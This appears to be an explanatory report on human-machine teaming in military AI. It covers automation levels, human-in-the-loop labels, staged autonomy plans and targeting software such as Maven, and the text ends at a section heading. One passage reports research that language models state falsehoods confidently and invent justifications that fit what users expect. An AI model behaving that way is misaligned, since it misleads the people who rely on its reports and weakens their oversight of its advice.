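# Human-machine teaming in military AI and the path to machine-only missions

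## What are human-machine teaming and machine-only missions?

In human-machine teaming, people and AI systems or robots share a task, each doing part of it and adjusting to the other. Armed forces use the term for work ranging from a fighter pilot directing drones that fly ahead of the aircraft to an analyst reviewing images in which software has already marked the objects of interest. In a machine-only mission, the side that sends the machines has no soldiers at the scene, and the machines make the decisions after launch without human steering or approval. Armed forces have mostly planned to reach such missions in stages. AI would first help soldiers and commanders see and decide, then people would work alongside robots, and finally machines would go alone, but only if commanders had found reason to trust them.

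Writers disagree about how broadly to define teaming. Nurkin and Siegel (2023), in *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, divide it into four elements: the humans, the machines, their interactions, and the interfaces, meaning the displays and controls people use to work with the machines. They want the US Department of Defense to include software with no physical form, because the great majority of human interactions with AI agents involve algorithms rather than robots. One of their examples is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme whose software detects, tags and traces objects or people in imagery so that analysts know where to look first.

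That definition is wide enough to include almost any computer with a user. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), written by a US scientific advisory committee, uses a stricter one. An AI system is part of a team when it has its own role, and it and the other members depend on each other. It need not resemble a person (the committee compares it to working animals), and being on the team does not determine who controls whom. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review that found 76 empirical articles on the subject, also requires the machine to direct some of its own behaviour. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) applied similar standards in *Trusted Partners* and judged that the intelligent systems of the time were largely tools and not yet teammates.

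The National Academies describe an experiment that shows the gap between the two. A software agent helped a human crew control a remotely piloted aircraft. The agent could exchange messages in restricted English, but it did not offer the others the information they needed, so they had to ask for it, which delayed their work on targets. The people then began to behave the same way, and coordination broke down across the whole crew.

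### One trench, five ways

In a hypothetical example, a platoon of about thirty soldiers has to find out who occupies a trench at the edge of a wood and then seize it. It could do this in at least five ways.

- **Map display.** The soldiers carry a tablet that shows their own positions and the enemy positions that others have reported. They scout the trench and storm it themselves.
- **AI advice.** Software also searches drone footage for firing positions and proposes routes of approach in order of merit. The platoon leader picks one, and the soldiers attack.
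- **Robots alongside.** A small tracked robot with a camera and a machine gun goes in ahead of the soldiers, who follow and clear the trench with it.
- **Remote control.** Operators a few kilometres back drive the robots and fire their guns. No soldier of theirs comes near the trench.
- **Machines alone.** A commander gives the robots an objective, a boundary and a time limit, and launches them. Software does the rest, including the choice of whom to shoot.

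### Situational awareness and decision support

Whoever chooses the approach to the trench needs situational awareness. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley gave the standard definition in 1988, and the National Academies build on it. Her definition has three levels: perception (knowing what is around you), comprehension (knowing what it means) and projection (knowing what is likely to happen next).

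At the trench, perception is noticing two machine guns, some freshly dug earth and a cable running back into the wood. Comprehension is working out that the guns cover the open field but not the drainage ditch, and that the cable is a telephone line, so the defenders can call for artillery. A soldier can see the cable without understanding what it is for. Projection is expecting the first shells about five minutes after the first shot.

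*Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) identifies attention and working memory as critical limits on how much of a situation a person can take in and interpret. Decision support software sorts information, proposes options or ranks them while a person decides. It can ease those limits at each level of situation awareness by marking the guns in the footage (perception), shading the ground each gun can hit (comprehension) and estimating when reinforcements could arrive (projection). It may then go beyond situation awareness and propose a course of action, which is a plan for which forces do what, when and by which route.

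Better awareness seems to go with better results. The National Academies cite a meta-analysis by Endsley that includes 47 studies, some of them military, in which awareness predicted performance. That figure counts only studies that found a link, so it doesn't show how strong the link is or how often researchers looked for one and found none.

By the committee's definition, a team has awareness only to the degree that each member knows what his or her own job requires, so more information on more screens is not enough. If the drone operator has spotted the cable but the platoon leader, who needs to know about it, has not been told, the team's awareness falls short. Robots add another difficulty because people and machines sense and interpret the scene differently. A robot's thermal camera may pick up a warm body behind a wall that no soldier can see, while the soldiers hear a shout of surrender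 that the robot cannot detect.

### Automation by function

A single scale from manual to automatic doesn't fully describe the five ways of taking the trench, because automation can be high in some functions and low in others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision. This model replaced the single scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978.

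The US Army's THAAD system, which intercepts ballistic missiles, shows why it is useful to rate each stage of a task separately. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) rates THAAD's automation as relatively high in gathering information, analysing it and selecting a decision, but low in execution, which a person controls. A single score for the whole system would hide that the person's role is greatest in execution.

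For the trench, the table below combines gathering and analysing under "perceives". "Decides" means only that the machine's output determines what happens next, with no person choosing in between.

| Way of taking the trench | Own soldiers there? | Who perceives | Who decides | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map display | Yes | Soldiers, with reported positions on a screen | Soldiers | Soldiers |
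| AI advice | Yes | Soldiers and software | Platoon leader, from a ranked list | Soldiers |
| Robots alongside | Yes | Soldiers and robots | Soldiers, apart from small choices such as the robot's path round a crater | Soldiers and robots |
| Remote control | No | Operators, through the robots' cameras | Operators | Robots, under the operators' hands |
| Machines alone | No | Robots | Robots, within limits that people set before launch | Robots |

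A single scale would put the remote-control row in the wrong place. A robot that an operator drives by camera and joystick may have hardly any automation in any of the four functions, even though it looks like the most futuristic thing on the battlefield short of full autonomy. The AI-advice platoon, which fights on foot with rifles, may have a great deal of automation.

Which part of a task is automated also affects the errors people make. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which participants identified the most dangerous enemy unit on a simulated battlefield and chose a friendly unit to engage it. Some had an information aid that listed the possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units. Others had a decision aid that showed either every pairing in order of priority, the top three, or only the top one. The decision aids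 were right either 80 or 60 percent of the time.

When the advice was right, the decision aids improved accuracy more than the information aid did, and giving the single best answer helped most. Reliable decision aids also made people faster. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of decision aid, but not with the information aid. The drop was larger with the aid that was right 80 percent of the time, because people had fewer chances to learn that it could be wrong and so followed it more readily.

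Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo conclude from this experiment and an earlier air-defence study with a similar result that designers can automate the gathering and analysis of information to a very high level. They recommend only moderate automation of decisions unless it is very reliable, which they think is rare. The experiment was a screen exercise with a narrow choice, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for the right level of automation in a real weapon.

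It also helps to separate analysing from deciding. On their account, software that lays out three routes to the trench, with the length and cover of each, is still analysing. Once it ranks one first, it has done part of the deciding, even though the platoon leader still gives the order. Decision support therefore covers both kinds of help. The National Academies think recommendations may be useful if people can easily see the basis for them, but warn that even then the advice may bias the decision.

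Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question whether existing performance data can guide design in complex workplaces, and whether frameworks of levels are useful for highly automated systems. This is a serious objection to using levels to predict how well a team of soldiers and robots will fight. It matters less here, because this report uses them only to specify exactly what a machine does in a mission and what people do.

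### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of military AI more often use three shorter labels. A person is in the loop when the machine waits for approval, on the loop when it acts unless someone stops it, and out of the loop when it acts and nobody can stop it. Teague's *How automation and AI can help warfighters in high stress situations*, which is a design consultancy's account and not official doctrine, describes being in the loop as opting in and being on the loop as holding a veto. In its example of a veto, a missile is approaching a fighter jet, and software starts the evasive manoeuvre and the countermeasures unless the pilot overrides it.

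The National Academies mean something weaker by "on the loop". In their definition, the system works too fast, or handles too much, for a person to keep up. Nobody expects the supervisor to catch an error before it happens, but they may be able to switch off the automation or change its behaviour afterwards. The same label therefore covers a supervisor who can stop the system from shooting the wounded man in the trench and one who can only intervene after it has shot him.

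Human-factors researchers also use "out of the loop" for the tendency of people who work with automation to be slower to notice when something has gone wrong and to understand the problem. A platoon leader who has approved thirty sound routes in a row may be out of the loop in this sense even though every route still needs the leader's approval. That leader would need calibrated trust, which means matching reliance on the machine to how reliable it is at the task in the current conditions.

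Even with agreed meanings, three labels for a whole mission would be too few, because a mission contains many decisions. Suppose robots attack the trench and an operator must confirm every shot. Software picks the route, which the operator may veto, and the robots steer round craters with nobody watching. Software also scans the camera feeds for figures it classes as armed and shows the operator only those. The operator is in the loop for the shots, on the loop for the route, and out of the loop for the steering and scanning, yet a spokesman could truthfully say that there was a human in the loop. The scanning may matter most, because an operator deciding whether to refuse a shot cannot ask about a white cloth outside the picture.

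The correct label can also change during the attack, even within minutes of launch. Engineers use the term "adaptive automation" for a system that changes its own level of automation as conditions change. If the enemy jams the radio link, the robots may stop, turn back, or carry on under their own software, depending on what someone programmed weeks earlier.

*Designing by Degree*, a study of an uncrewed naval vessel, applied this finer approach by linking the three loop labels to a framework of eight levels of automation. Experts assessed three designs. Two delegated work to the vessel uniformly, by task or by goal, and the third mixed levels of automation across the stages of a decision. The experts found that the mixed design best matched operational, regulatory and technical realities. This was expert opinion on one case, not a test of performance, but it is consistent with the trench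 example. In both, the useful question is who makes each decision and whether that person has the time and information to decide otherwise.

### Who is there, and who decides

News reports of robot attacks often conflate whether soldiers were at the scene with whether people made the decisions. An uncrewed mission has none of one's own soldiers at the scene, though people may steer the machines from afar. A machine-only mission is an uncrewed mission in which machines also make the decisions after launch. Drone footage of the trench could look the same whether the machines were remotely controlled or acting alone: tracked vehicles cross a field, guns fire, and nobody in friendly uniform appears. To tell the two apart, one would need to know what passed over the radio link and who approved what. The same is true of the robot assaults that have made headlines in the war in Ukraine.

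Whether people are present and who makes the decisions are separate questions. The fighter pilot under missile attack is at the scene while software chooses the manoeuvre. With remote control, people make every decision but no soldier is at the trench. A mission can also remove only some of the people from the scene. Konaev and colleagues cite an estimate by researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, that a supply convoy with soldiers in the lead truck and uncrewed trucks behind would put 37 percent fewer soldiers at risk than current practice. That reduction comes from taking people out of the trucks, so it would be much the same if other people drove the uncrewed trucks by radio from a safe place.

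In a machine-only mission, people still build and test the software, choose the trench, draw the boundary and order the launch. They leave the remaining decisions to the machines, and how much remains varies widely. A missile that flies to coordinates a person has picked needs no approval on the way either, but it has little left to decide. Robots that enter the trench have to determine which people are fighters, whether one of them is trying to surrender, and when to stop shooting.

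A mission is harder to classify when a supervisor watches the robots and can call them off with an abort switch. The supervisor has not approved anything, but pressing the switch would be a human decision. The most workable test is probably whether the robots would still have taken the trench if the supervisor had been asleep. If so, the machines were making the decisions, and the switch was a safeguard whose value depends on how quickly someone could have noticed a mistake and pressed it.

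## Why do armed forces plan to start with support?

The US Army's Robotic and Autonomous Systems Strategy, published in March 2017, schedules the move from assistance to autonomy over three periods running to 2040. The U.S. Army's *RAS Strategy* (2016), a draft from the previous September, called the near-term goals realistic, the mid-term goals feasible and the far-term goals visionary. The final version moved the starting year from 2016 to 2017 and kept much the same priorities, judging by C4ISRNET's *Robots are here to stay in the Army, says report* (2017).

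| Period | What the machines were to do | How much they were to do by themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Near (2017–2020) | Scout for foot soldiers, carry their loads, clear routes, dispose of bombs, follow a crewed truck in a convoy | Some functions, with people steering most robots |
| Middle (2021–2030) | Watch wide areas in swarms, drive convoys with nobody in the lead truck, fight as the first uncrewed combat vehicles | All the driving in convoys, but only part of the work in combat vehicles |
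| Far (2031–2040) | Scout in swarms ahead of the troops, deliver cargo by air, manoeuvre in combat, destroy targets deep in enemy territory | Movement and manoeuvre, with people keeping the critical decisions |

The Army did not expect full autonomy across the force until the far term. Even then, it wanted a person in or on the loop of every system, and its example of a decision for an operator was the use of lethal systems. This requirement is hard to reconcile with its picture of armed robots "working alone or in pairs" far behind enemy lines, where a radio link would be hardest to keep. The planners foresaw attacks on those links and wanted backup communications.

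A separate Army plan, outlined in slides for a conference of the NDIA, a US defence industry association, gave more detail about weapons. It described a "robotic wingman" that would accompany crewed vehicles. Operators would drive it remotely until 2023, it would do part of the driving until 2035, and it would navigate by itself from 2035 to 2045. Even in that last period, people would still operate its weapons remotely.

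### Five building blocks and three phases

In November 2015, Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, named five building blocks of the Third Offset Strategy he was promoting, but gave no timetable for them. The strategy was an attempt to deter Russia and China through technology and new ways of fighting instead of matching their numbers. The first two offsets had relied on tactical nuclear weapons and then on precision-guided weapons. In the discussion, transcribed in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum*, Work said learning machines would respond to missiles, jamming and cyber attacks, and human-machine collaboration would help people make better decisions faster. Assisted human operations would give soldiers wearable electronics and software. Human-machine combat teaming would pair crewed with uncrewed systems, and autonomous weapons were last on the list.

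Work described the five items on his list as parts of one network, not as steps from support to autonomy. The first item, learning machines, would also act by themselves in some cases. His example, according to *Pentagon Official Details Future Needs to Deter Threats* (2015), was Israel's Iron Dome, which works out where incoming missiles will land and ignores those heading for unpopulated areas. The last item changed to "semi-autonomous" weapons within a month of the forum, as MITRE's *Third Offset Strategy* records, and to network-enabled autonomous weapons by September 2016, according to *Human-Machine Networks Will Improve Commander Decisions* (2016). Brookings' *Technology and the Third Offset Foster Innovation* says planners knew the end goals of the first two offsets from the start, unlike those of the Third.

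Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Restoring the Asymmetry* reports that Work gave an assurance that the Pentagon wanted to speed up and improve human control of forces, not replace it. SCSP (2024), a policy guide to human-machine teaming, likewise treats the combination of human judgement and technology as central to an offset strategy. On this view, teaming is worth having for its own sake and needn't lead to machines fighting alone.

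The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (Joint Concept Note 1/18, 2018) looks ahead to 2035 and describes three overlapping phases, called augment, parallel and supersede. In the first, machines add to existing forces, mostly under remote control and with software for narrow jobs such as recognising faces. In the second, they operate beside older equipment as its equals, and in the third they make some of that equipment obsolete. The note gives no dates for the phases. The ministry thought progress would probably be exponential, which made the timing impossible to predict with any confidence.

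Its model was the aeroplane. In the First World War, aircraft scouted for battleships and helped to direct their guns. By 1941, aircraft carriers dominated war at sea, although navies had spent most of their money between the wars on better battleships. The analogy is about one kind of equipment replacing another, and the aircraft that sank battleships had pilots. It therefore supports the prediction that cheap drones will displace expensive platforms better than any prediction about machines making decisions. The "supersede" phase likewise describes new equipment replacing old, although it is easy to misread as machines replacing people. The Australian Army's *Robotic & Autonomous Systems (RAS) Strategy* comes closer to describing the replacement of people. It runs from remote control through optional crews to "trusted autonomy", with the labels "enhance", "augment" and "replace".

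### The Chinese version

Chinese military writers also think in stages, but they apply them to the modernisation of the whole armed forces. The Strategy Bridge's *数字化* ("digitalization") sets out Major General Wang Kebin's sequence, which runs from digitalization through networks to "intelligentization", the spread of AI through all military work. Most of the writers surveyed in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, by the US research organisation CNA, don't explicitly define the warfare that is supposed to result, but they agree that it will combine human and machine intelligence.

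Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS, 2022) describes an end state in which uncrewed systems take the central role on the battlefield and people withdraw to the rear to decide strategy and command campaigns. CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* adds that the replacement of front-line troops is expected to be gradual and that the theorists see the most potential in the air, where crewed "mothership" fighters would direct autonomous drones. Missions in which commanders in the rear steered the machines or approved their attacks would be uncrewed but not machine-only.

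The resemblance to American plans is weak evidence that the order is right. Chinese officers studied the Third Offset closely, as The Strategy Bridge points out, so the two countries did not reach their ideas independently. The Chinese writings are also proposals rather than accounts of what the military has done. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviewed articles by Chinese experts, many of whom worried that their own forces were behind the US military in developing and fielding AI.

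### Four reasons for the order

Armed forces start with support partly because the technology is immature. The UK Ministry of Defence warned in 2018 that AI tends to fail catastrophically at the edge of its capabilities, whereas a person in a new situation usually manages an imperfect response that still works. AI is also hard to certify. Engineers are used to defence equipment that always responds to the same event in the same way, but many AI techniques are less predictable and cannot show why they reached a decision. The ministry limited these judgements to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks.

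This argument relies on bad advice doing less harm than bad action, which is plausible as long as someone checks the advice. It also relies on advising being easier for a machine than acting, which the ministry's own rule of thumb gives reason to doubt. The ministry held that a task suits a machine when people can write down clear rules, measures of success and features to recognise, however mentally demanding the task is for a human. That is why accounting has proved easier to automate than waiting on tables. By the same rule, shooting down a missile may be easier to automate than advising a general on the enemy's intentions.

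Legal responsibility is another reason. The UK Ministry of Defence wanted risk to remain a human responsibility and asked for ways to demonstrate "meaningful human accountability". If a person makes the decision, there is somebody to hold to account. This assumes that the person really does decide, and the ministry recognised that if software filters the information until only one option looks rational, the operator's choice is an illusion. It also suggested that some highly automated weapons might one day comply with the law of armed conflict better than people do, and that a state might then struggle to justify not using them. In that case, the legal argument could favour less human involvement.

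Armed forces also need soldiers to accept the machines. The ministry named four things that affect trust: understanding how a system works, being able to predict what it will do, familiarity with it, and the context of its use. It expected forces to buy many more machines as the machines proved reliable. Support roles let them do so at low risk, since soldiers can work with a robot for years before anything serious depends on it.

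That assumes trust earned in one role is a good guide to another. But a truck that has followed a crewed leader for 10,000 kilometres without trouble has not been tested on choosing a route under fire. Familiarity can also raise confidence faster than the evidence warrants. The ministry called trust emotional as well as intellectual, and calibrated trust requires a soldier to notice when their feelings about a machine no longer match what they know about it.

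The most important reason is the belief that a person can catch bad advice before it does harm. This belief supports the other three reasons, because if somebody reliably spots the software's mistakes, its immaturity is tolerable and a commander can fairly answer for it. The ministry considered well-integrated human operators critical for guarding against catastrophic errors, partly because of lessons from American air defence accidents. This check works only if the person has enough time, attention and independent information to disagree.

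The same British document gives good reasons to doubt that they will. The ministry observed that people struggle to stay attentive while monitoring a system, which makes them slow to act in a crisis. In 2016 trials by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the company QinetiQ, operators could manage four or five systems at once, provided none of them needed concentrated attention. They could keep watching four video feeds from circling drones, but flying one aircraft through complex terrain while avoiding threats took all of an operator's attention, and the other systems went unwatched. A supervisor is therefore most likely to miss an error when another machine is already in trouble. The experiment by Rovira and colleagues, in which wrong recommendations made people less accurate, gives another reason for doubt, though it doesn't settle how often human review catches errors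 in practice.

### Autonomy that came first

Armed forces were using weapons that fire by themselves long before they wrote these plans. The US Navy began installing Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships from missiles, in 1980. Once the crew has switched it to automatic, it searches for incoming threats, tracks them and fires without further approval. The UK government, as quoted in the 2018 note, said it did not operate lethal autonomous weapons or plan to develop them, but accepted that Phalanx was "very highly automated".

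After launch, people have even less control over Israel's Harpy, an anti-radar loitering munition in service by the 1990s, than over Phalanx, which a nearby crew can switch off. Harpy patrols an area until it detects a radar signal that matches one in its memory, then dives at the source without an operator choosing the individual radar.

Three features made such tasks suitable. The machine has to recognise only a few distinctive types of target, such as a fast object closing on the ship or a known pattern of radar pulses. The surroundings are usually open, with few bystanders in the sky above a warship at sea. And there may be only seconds to react. Work spoke of missiles arriving at Mach 6, or about two kilometres a second, which would cover the last twenty kilometres in roughly ten seconds. If a person had to approve each shot, the ship might not fire in time.

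Harpy fits this description less well than Phalanx. A radar signal identifies the type of transmitter but not who is near it, and Harpy can circle for hours, so it is not short of time. Its autonomy makes more sense as a way to hit radars that switch on only briefly, in places where the operator may have no link to the weapon. Favourable conditions also do not guarantee safety, since Patriot air defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

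As a case similar to the trench at the edge of the wood, the ministry used an assault in a town to explain why soldiers there would be among the last to be replaced. They must judge whether someone with a gun is a combatant or a child who has picked one up. They must also open doors, climb ladders and shift rubble, tasks that people do almost by instinct but that were exceptionally difficult or impossible for robots.

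Support therefore does not have to come before autonomy. Narrow autonomy arrived decades before broad teaming because it suited particular tasks. The planners partly allowed for this. Work put fast-reacting machines at the top of his list. The U.S. Army recognised that speed and the amount of information might overwhelm human decision-making in certain defensive missions, though it described AI's contribution there as faster and better decisions within human-machine collaboration. The staged order is easier to defend for ground combat among civilians, which has none of the three features. Even there, a commander would do better to consider how clear and confined a task is than which stage the army has reached.

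### The 2017 dates and what followed

In late 2026, the Army is a little past the middle of its second period, and it has made the most progress with the modest equipment promised for the first. The Army expected load-carrying robots to accompany foot patrols in cities by 2025, according to Army News Service's *'Mad scientists' discuss emerging tech as Army releases strategy on robots*, and in 2019 it ordered more than 600 of them. These robots provide real support, but that is a small number for an army of its size.

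Driverless convoys have developed more slowly. The 2016 draft included a scenario set in April 2025 in which an enemy has invaded an ally, and uncrewed trucks following a crewed one carry fuel and ammunition 700 miles to an American armoured brigade. In its budget plans for fiscal year 2019, the U.S. Army intended one crewed truck to lead up to seven uncrewed ones, starting with up to three followers that could still carry a driver. By the middle period, even the lead truck was supposed to be uncrewed. In 2025 the Army was still testing prototype driverless trucks.

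Uncrewed combat vehicles are further behind. The 22 robotics programmes that the Army presented in April 2019 included light, medium and heavy versions (NDIA, 2019). In 2025 the Army halted the robotic combat vehicle programme, which was meant to achieve the goal of introducing such vehicles by 2030. The planners had expected difficulty, calling off-road driving the greatest technological challenge for these vehicles.

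In November 2015, Work said that if the first one through a breach in ten years' time wasn't a robot, "shame on us". Ten years later, American soldiers still expected to go through first.

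## What does AI decision support do in military use now?

Software for military staff has spread much faster than the robots in the US Army's 2017 plan. The main example is the Maven Smart System, a program that lets staff find a target on a map, choose a weapon and order the strike. It grew out of Project Maven and is developed mainly by the American company Palantir. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 that September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a permanent programme with its own funding by the end of September.

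### From a drone feed to a strike

Maven first gathers data from sources including satellites, drones, radars, other sensors and intelligence reports, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026). The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. No staff could review all of this data. In 2022, an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

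Computer-vision models, which learn from millions of labelled images, therefore search the pictures for military objects before analysts do. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) describes yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. Analysts can confirm or correct each label. A yellow box means that something beside the barn resembles the launchers in the training images, but it does not establish whose launcher it is or whether a family is sheltering in the barn.

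Maven then puts the detection on one map with radar returns, intercepted signals and reports from other units. Before Maven, analysts consulted separate systems and sometimes printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said that people spent about 97 percent of their time gathering the data and 3 percent analysing it. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems and is spreading into logistics. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) warns that one sensor can supply so much of the merged data that both people and software rely on it too heavily.

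If the launcher looks real, a user selects it as a possible target. Staff narrow the list to lawful, valid targets and rank them by priority. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handled Maven's imagery work, said in March 2026 that the system could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Army leaders have set a similar goal of 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a team of 20 divided that work, with one person reviewing each case, they would have 72 seconds per case.

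The next step is to choose a weapon. An algorithm compares the aircraft, rocket launchers and guns within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel, then ranks them, so part of the decision is already automated.

The request then goes to the chain of command for approval, and a person orders the strike in the same program. Palantir says its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for choosing and approving targets, according to *Pentagon prelomio*, an article on the Croatian news site tportal. But it is harder to establish how much real choice approvers have when software has already marked the launcher they see and paired it with an aircraft.

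After a strike, staff watch the result through the same sensors and can store a damage assessment. This check can confirm that the weapon destroyed the marked object, but it is less suited to catching a misidentification, such as a farm machine recorded as a launcher, because the analyst starts from that record.

### Questions in plain English

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, lets users ask questions about all this data in ordinary sentences. Maven has used Claude, a model made by Anthropic. In CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026), military and industry sources confirmed that Claude was still in use at an exercise in Morocco that year, despite Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the model's use.

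Wired, as relayed by NDTV, describes how an analyst uses a chatbot in Palantir's demonstrations. An alert tells the analyst about unusual enemy activity in radar or satellite imagery. The analyst asks what unit it could be, and the chatbot suggests an armoured battalion, based on the pattern of equipment. The analyst can send a drone for a closer look, then ask in the same conversation for courses of action, and the chatbot offers several, including an airstrike and long-range artillery. CSIS notes that a similar Palantir demonstration from 2023 showed planned capabilities, so these demonstrations are better evidence of the intended use than of what staff do in a war.

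Language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections, such as sightings of trucks, according to Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at Whitworth's agency. Another tool helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies, which is normally a slow process. CSIS repeats an unnamed official's estimate, from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS doesn't explain how either figure was measured.

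A language model's errors are harder to catch than a misplaced yellow box. An analyst can look inside the box and see a tractor, but a sentence about an armoured battalion may rest on hundreds of detections that the analyst would have to open one by one. Asking the model for its reasons helps only partly. Probasco and her co-authors warn that language models state falsehoods confidently and invent justifications that fit what the user expects, and they cite research in which such explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice. They would let a trained intelligence officer use a model to summarise reports, but would not give it to a senior commander who lacks the background to spot what it missed.

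Some of the output may be produced without an analyst. Whitworth said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, according to a longer copy of the Tom's Hardware article on SoylentNews (2026). The commander about to act on such intelligence would be the first person able to notice a mistake in it.

### Maps for soldiers

For soldiers in the field, decision support is more often a map on a phone or tablet. Many US units use the Team Awareness Kit, an app that began on Android phones. Each phone finds its position by satellite navigation and sends it over the unit's radio network, so friendly troops appear on everyone's map as moving symbols. A robot with a suitable transmitter can appear too. An enemy appears only after a soldier, a drone operator or detection software has reported one.

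A soldier should therefore rely on some symbols more than others. A friend's position is a measurement, usually a recent one, though jamming can block or falsify it. An enemy's position is only what somebody has reported, and the machine gun may have moved since. Civilians do not transmit their positions. The platoon leader outside the trench could mistake an empty patch of map for safe ground when it means only that nobody has reported anything there.

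The same kind of display can direct robots. At the exercise in Morocco, African Lion 2026, the American company Overland AI showed an armed uncrewed vehicle called ULTRA. The operator picked a destination with a few clicks on a laptop, and the vehicle found its own way around obstacles while its cameras and sensors sent information back. The operator also fired its machine gun remotely. First Lieutenant Vincent Gasparri, who leads a US Army innovation team, estimated that two robots had replaced about 40 people in one exercise. His estimate reflects how many soldiers could stay out of danger, but it doesn't measure whether the robots did the job as well as the soldiers would have.

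### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known evidence on Maven comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped to develop it through the Scarlet Dragon exercises. These began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise, and each cycle now starts with simple simulations and ends with units firing live rounds at practice targets. For *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for the research centre CSET, Probasco (2024) interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, and her team watched one development exercise in June 2023.

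She reports that the corps matched the performance of the US cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a cell many regard as the most efficient in American military history. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and the corps had about 20. Even if that ratio is only roughly right, the corps did the work with far fewer people.

This still compares an exercise with a war. The study reports the staffing but doesn't define the performance that the corps matched or give error rates. It covers how the Army and the companies built the system, and Probasco left out operational details because Maven was in use. The later team also had the benefit of twenty years of ordinary progress in computer networks. If Cukor was right about how much time people spent getting data together, a shared map without AI would have saved a good part of the work.

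The soldiers' response to worsening software is more useful for judging their trust in it, which was close to calibrated. They noticed that changing weather had made one algorithm less accurate and worked with its developers to improve it. In other cases, operators switched off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped.

The soldiers were well placed to notice the loss of accuracy because company engineers sat beside them and developers delivered new versions every 90 days. Few of the 100,000 people who now use Maven can have that much help. Users also can't always see when a system has become less accurate. Probasco, Toner and their colleagues give the example of a model that learns to find flooded buildings in pictures of Houston but may do poorly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape is different. They want forces to test each system under different conditions and tell users where it works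 badly.

During the African Lion 2026 exercise, staff in a command centre in Agadir used Maven to pass a target to an artillery unit hundreds of miles away, on a mock battlefield. Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero told CBS News that a decision in one exercise took three minutes and might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. That would be 40 to 60 times faster, but the evidence is thin. It covers one decision in one drill, and the older figure is an officer's estimate, not a timed run by a team without the software.

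A person approved the target in that drill. Leonguerrero also said that systems already exist that save more time by deciding when to fire without a person. His remark suggests that the pressure to save time will fall next on human approval, since a one-minute approval is hardly noticeable in a three-hour process but takes up a third of a three-minute one.

### The war with Iran

The United States has since used Maven at a much larger scale in the war with Iran that began in early 2026. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, later put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

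It is uncertain how much of this Maven made possible. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) explicitly assumes that Maven played a central part in the pace of strikes, and reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war. The number of targets hit also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available and how good the enemy's air defences are. The first day is a particularly poor test of how fast staff can find new targets, because planners can prepare a list long before a war starts. A better measure would be the time from the first sighting of a mobile launcher to the strike on it, with and without the software.

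US Air Force special operations crews used a different tool to protect their aircraft. *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports Senate testimony by Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the Air Force's special operations command. On the first day of the war, his staff realised that Iranian defences endangered their Reaper drones and other aircraft. Intelligence about the threats was top secret, and people needed 20 to 30 minutes to get it to a crew. A small team built AI "bots" that converted the relevant data to a lower classification and sent it to cockpits in two to three seconds.

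Faster warnings could protect aircraft. An aircraft flying at 300 miles an hour covers 100 miles in 20 minutes, so an old warning about a missile battery may arrive after the aircraft does. Conley told senators that data indicated the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" over 60 days. Seck's report does not include that data, and counting aircraft saved requires an estimate of how many Iran would otherwise have shot down, so this claim is less well supported than the claim about speed.

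Conley said people were on the loop rather than in the process the whole time. At two or three seconds a message, he must have meant the phrase in its weaker sense, since nobody could check each message before it goes out. That may be reasonable for threat warnings. A false warning sends a crew on a detour, although a missed one could lead to the loss of their aircraft, and a mistake in the conversion could expose a secret. The same speed would be much harder to justify for a list of people or buildings to attack.

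### Accuracy, civilian harm and rejected advice

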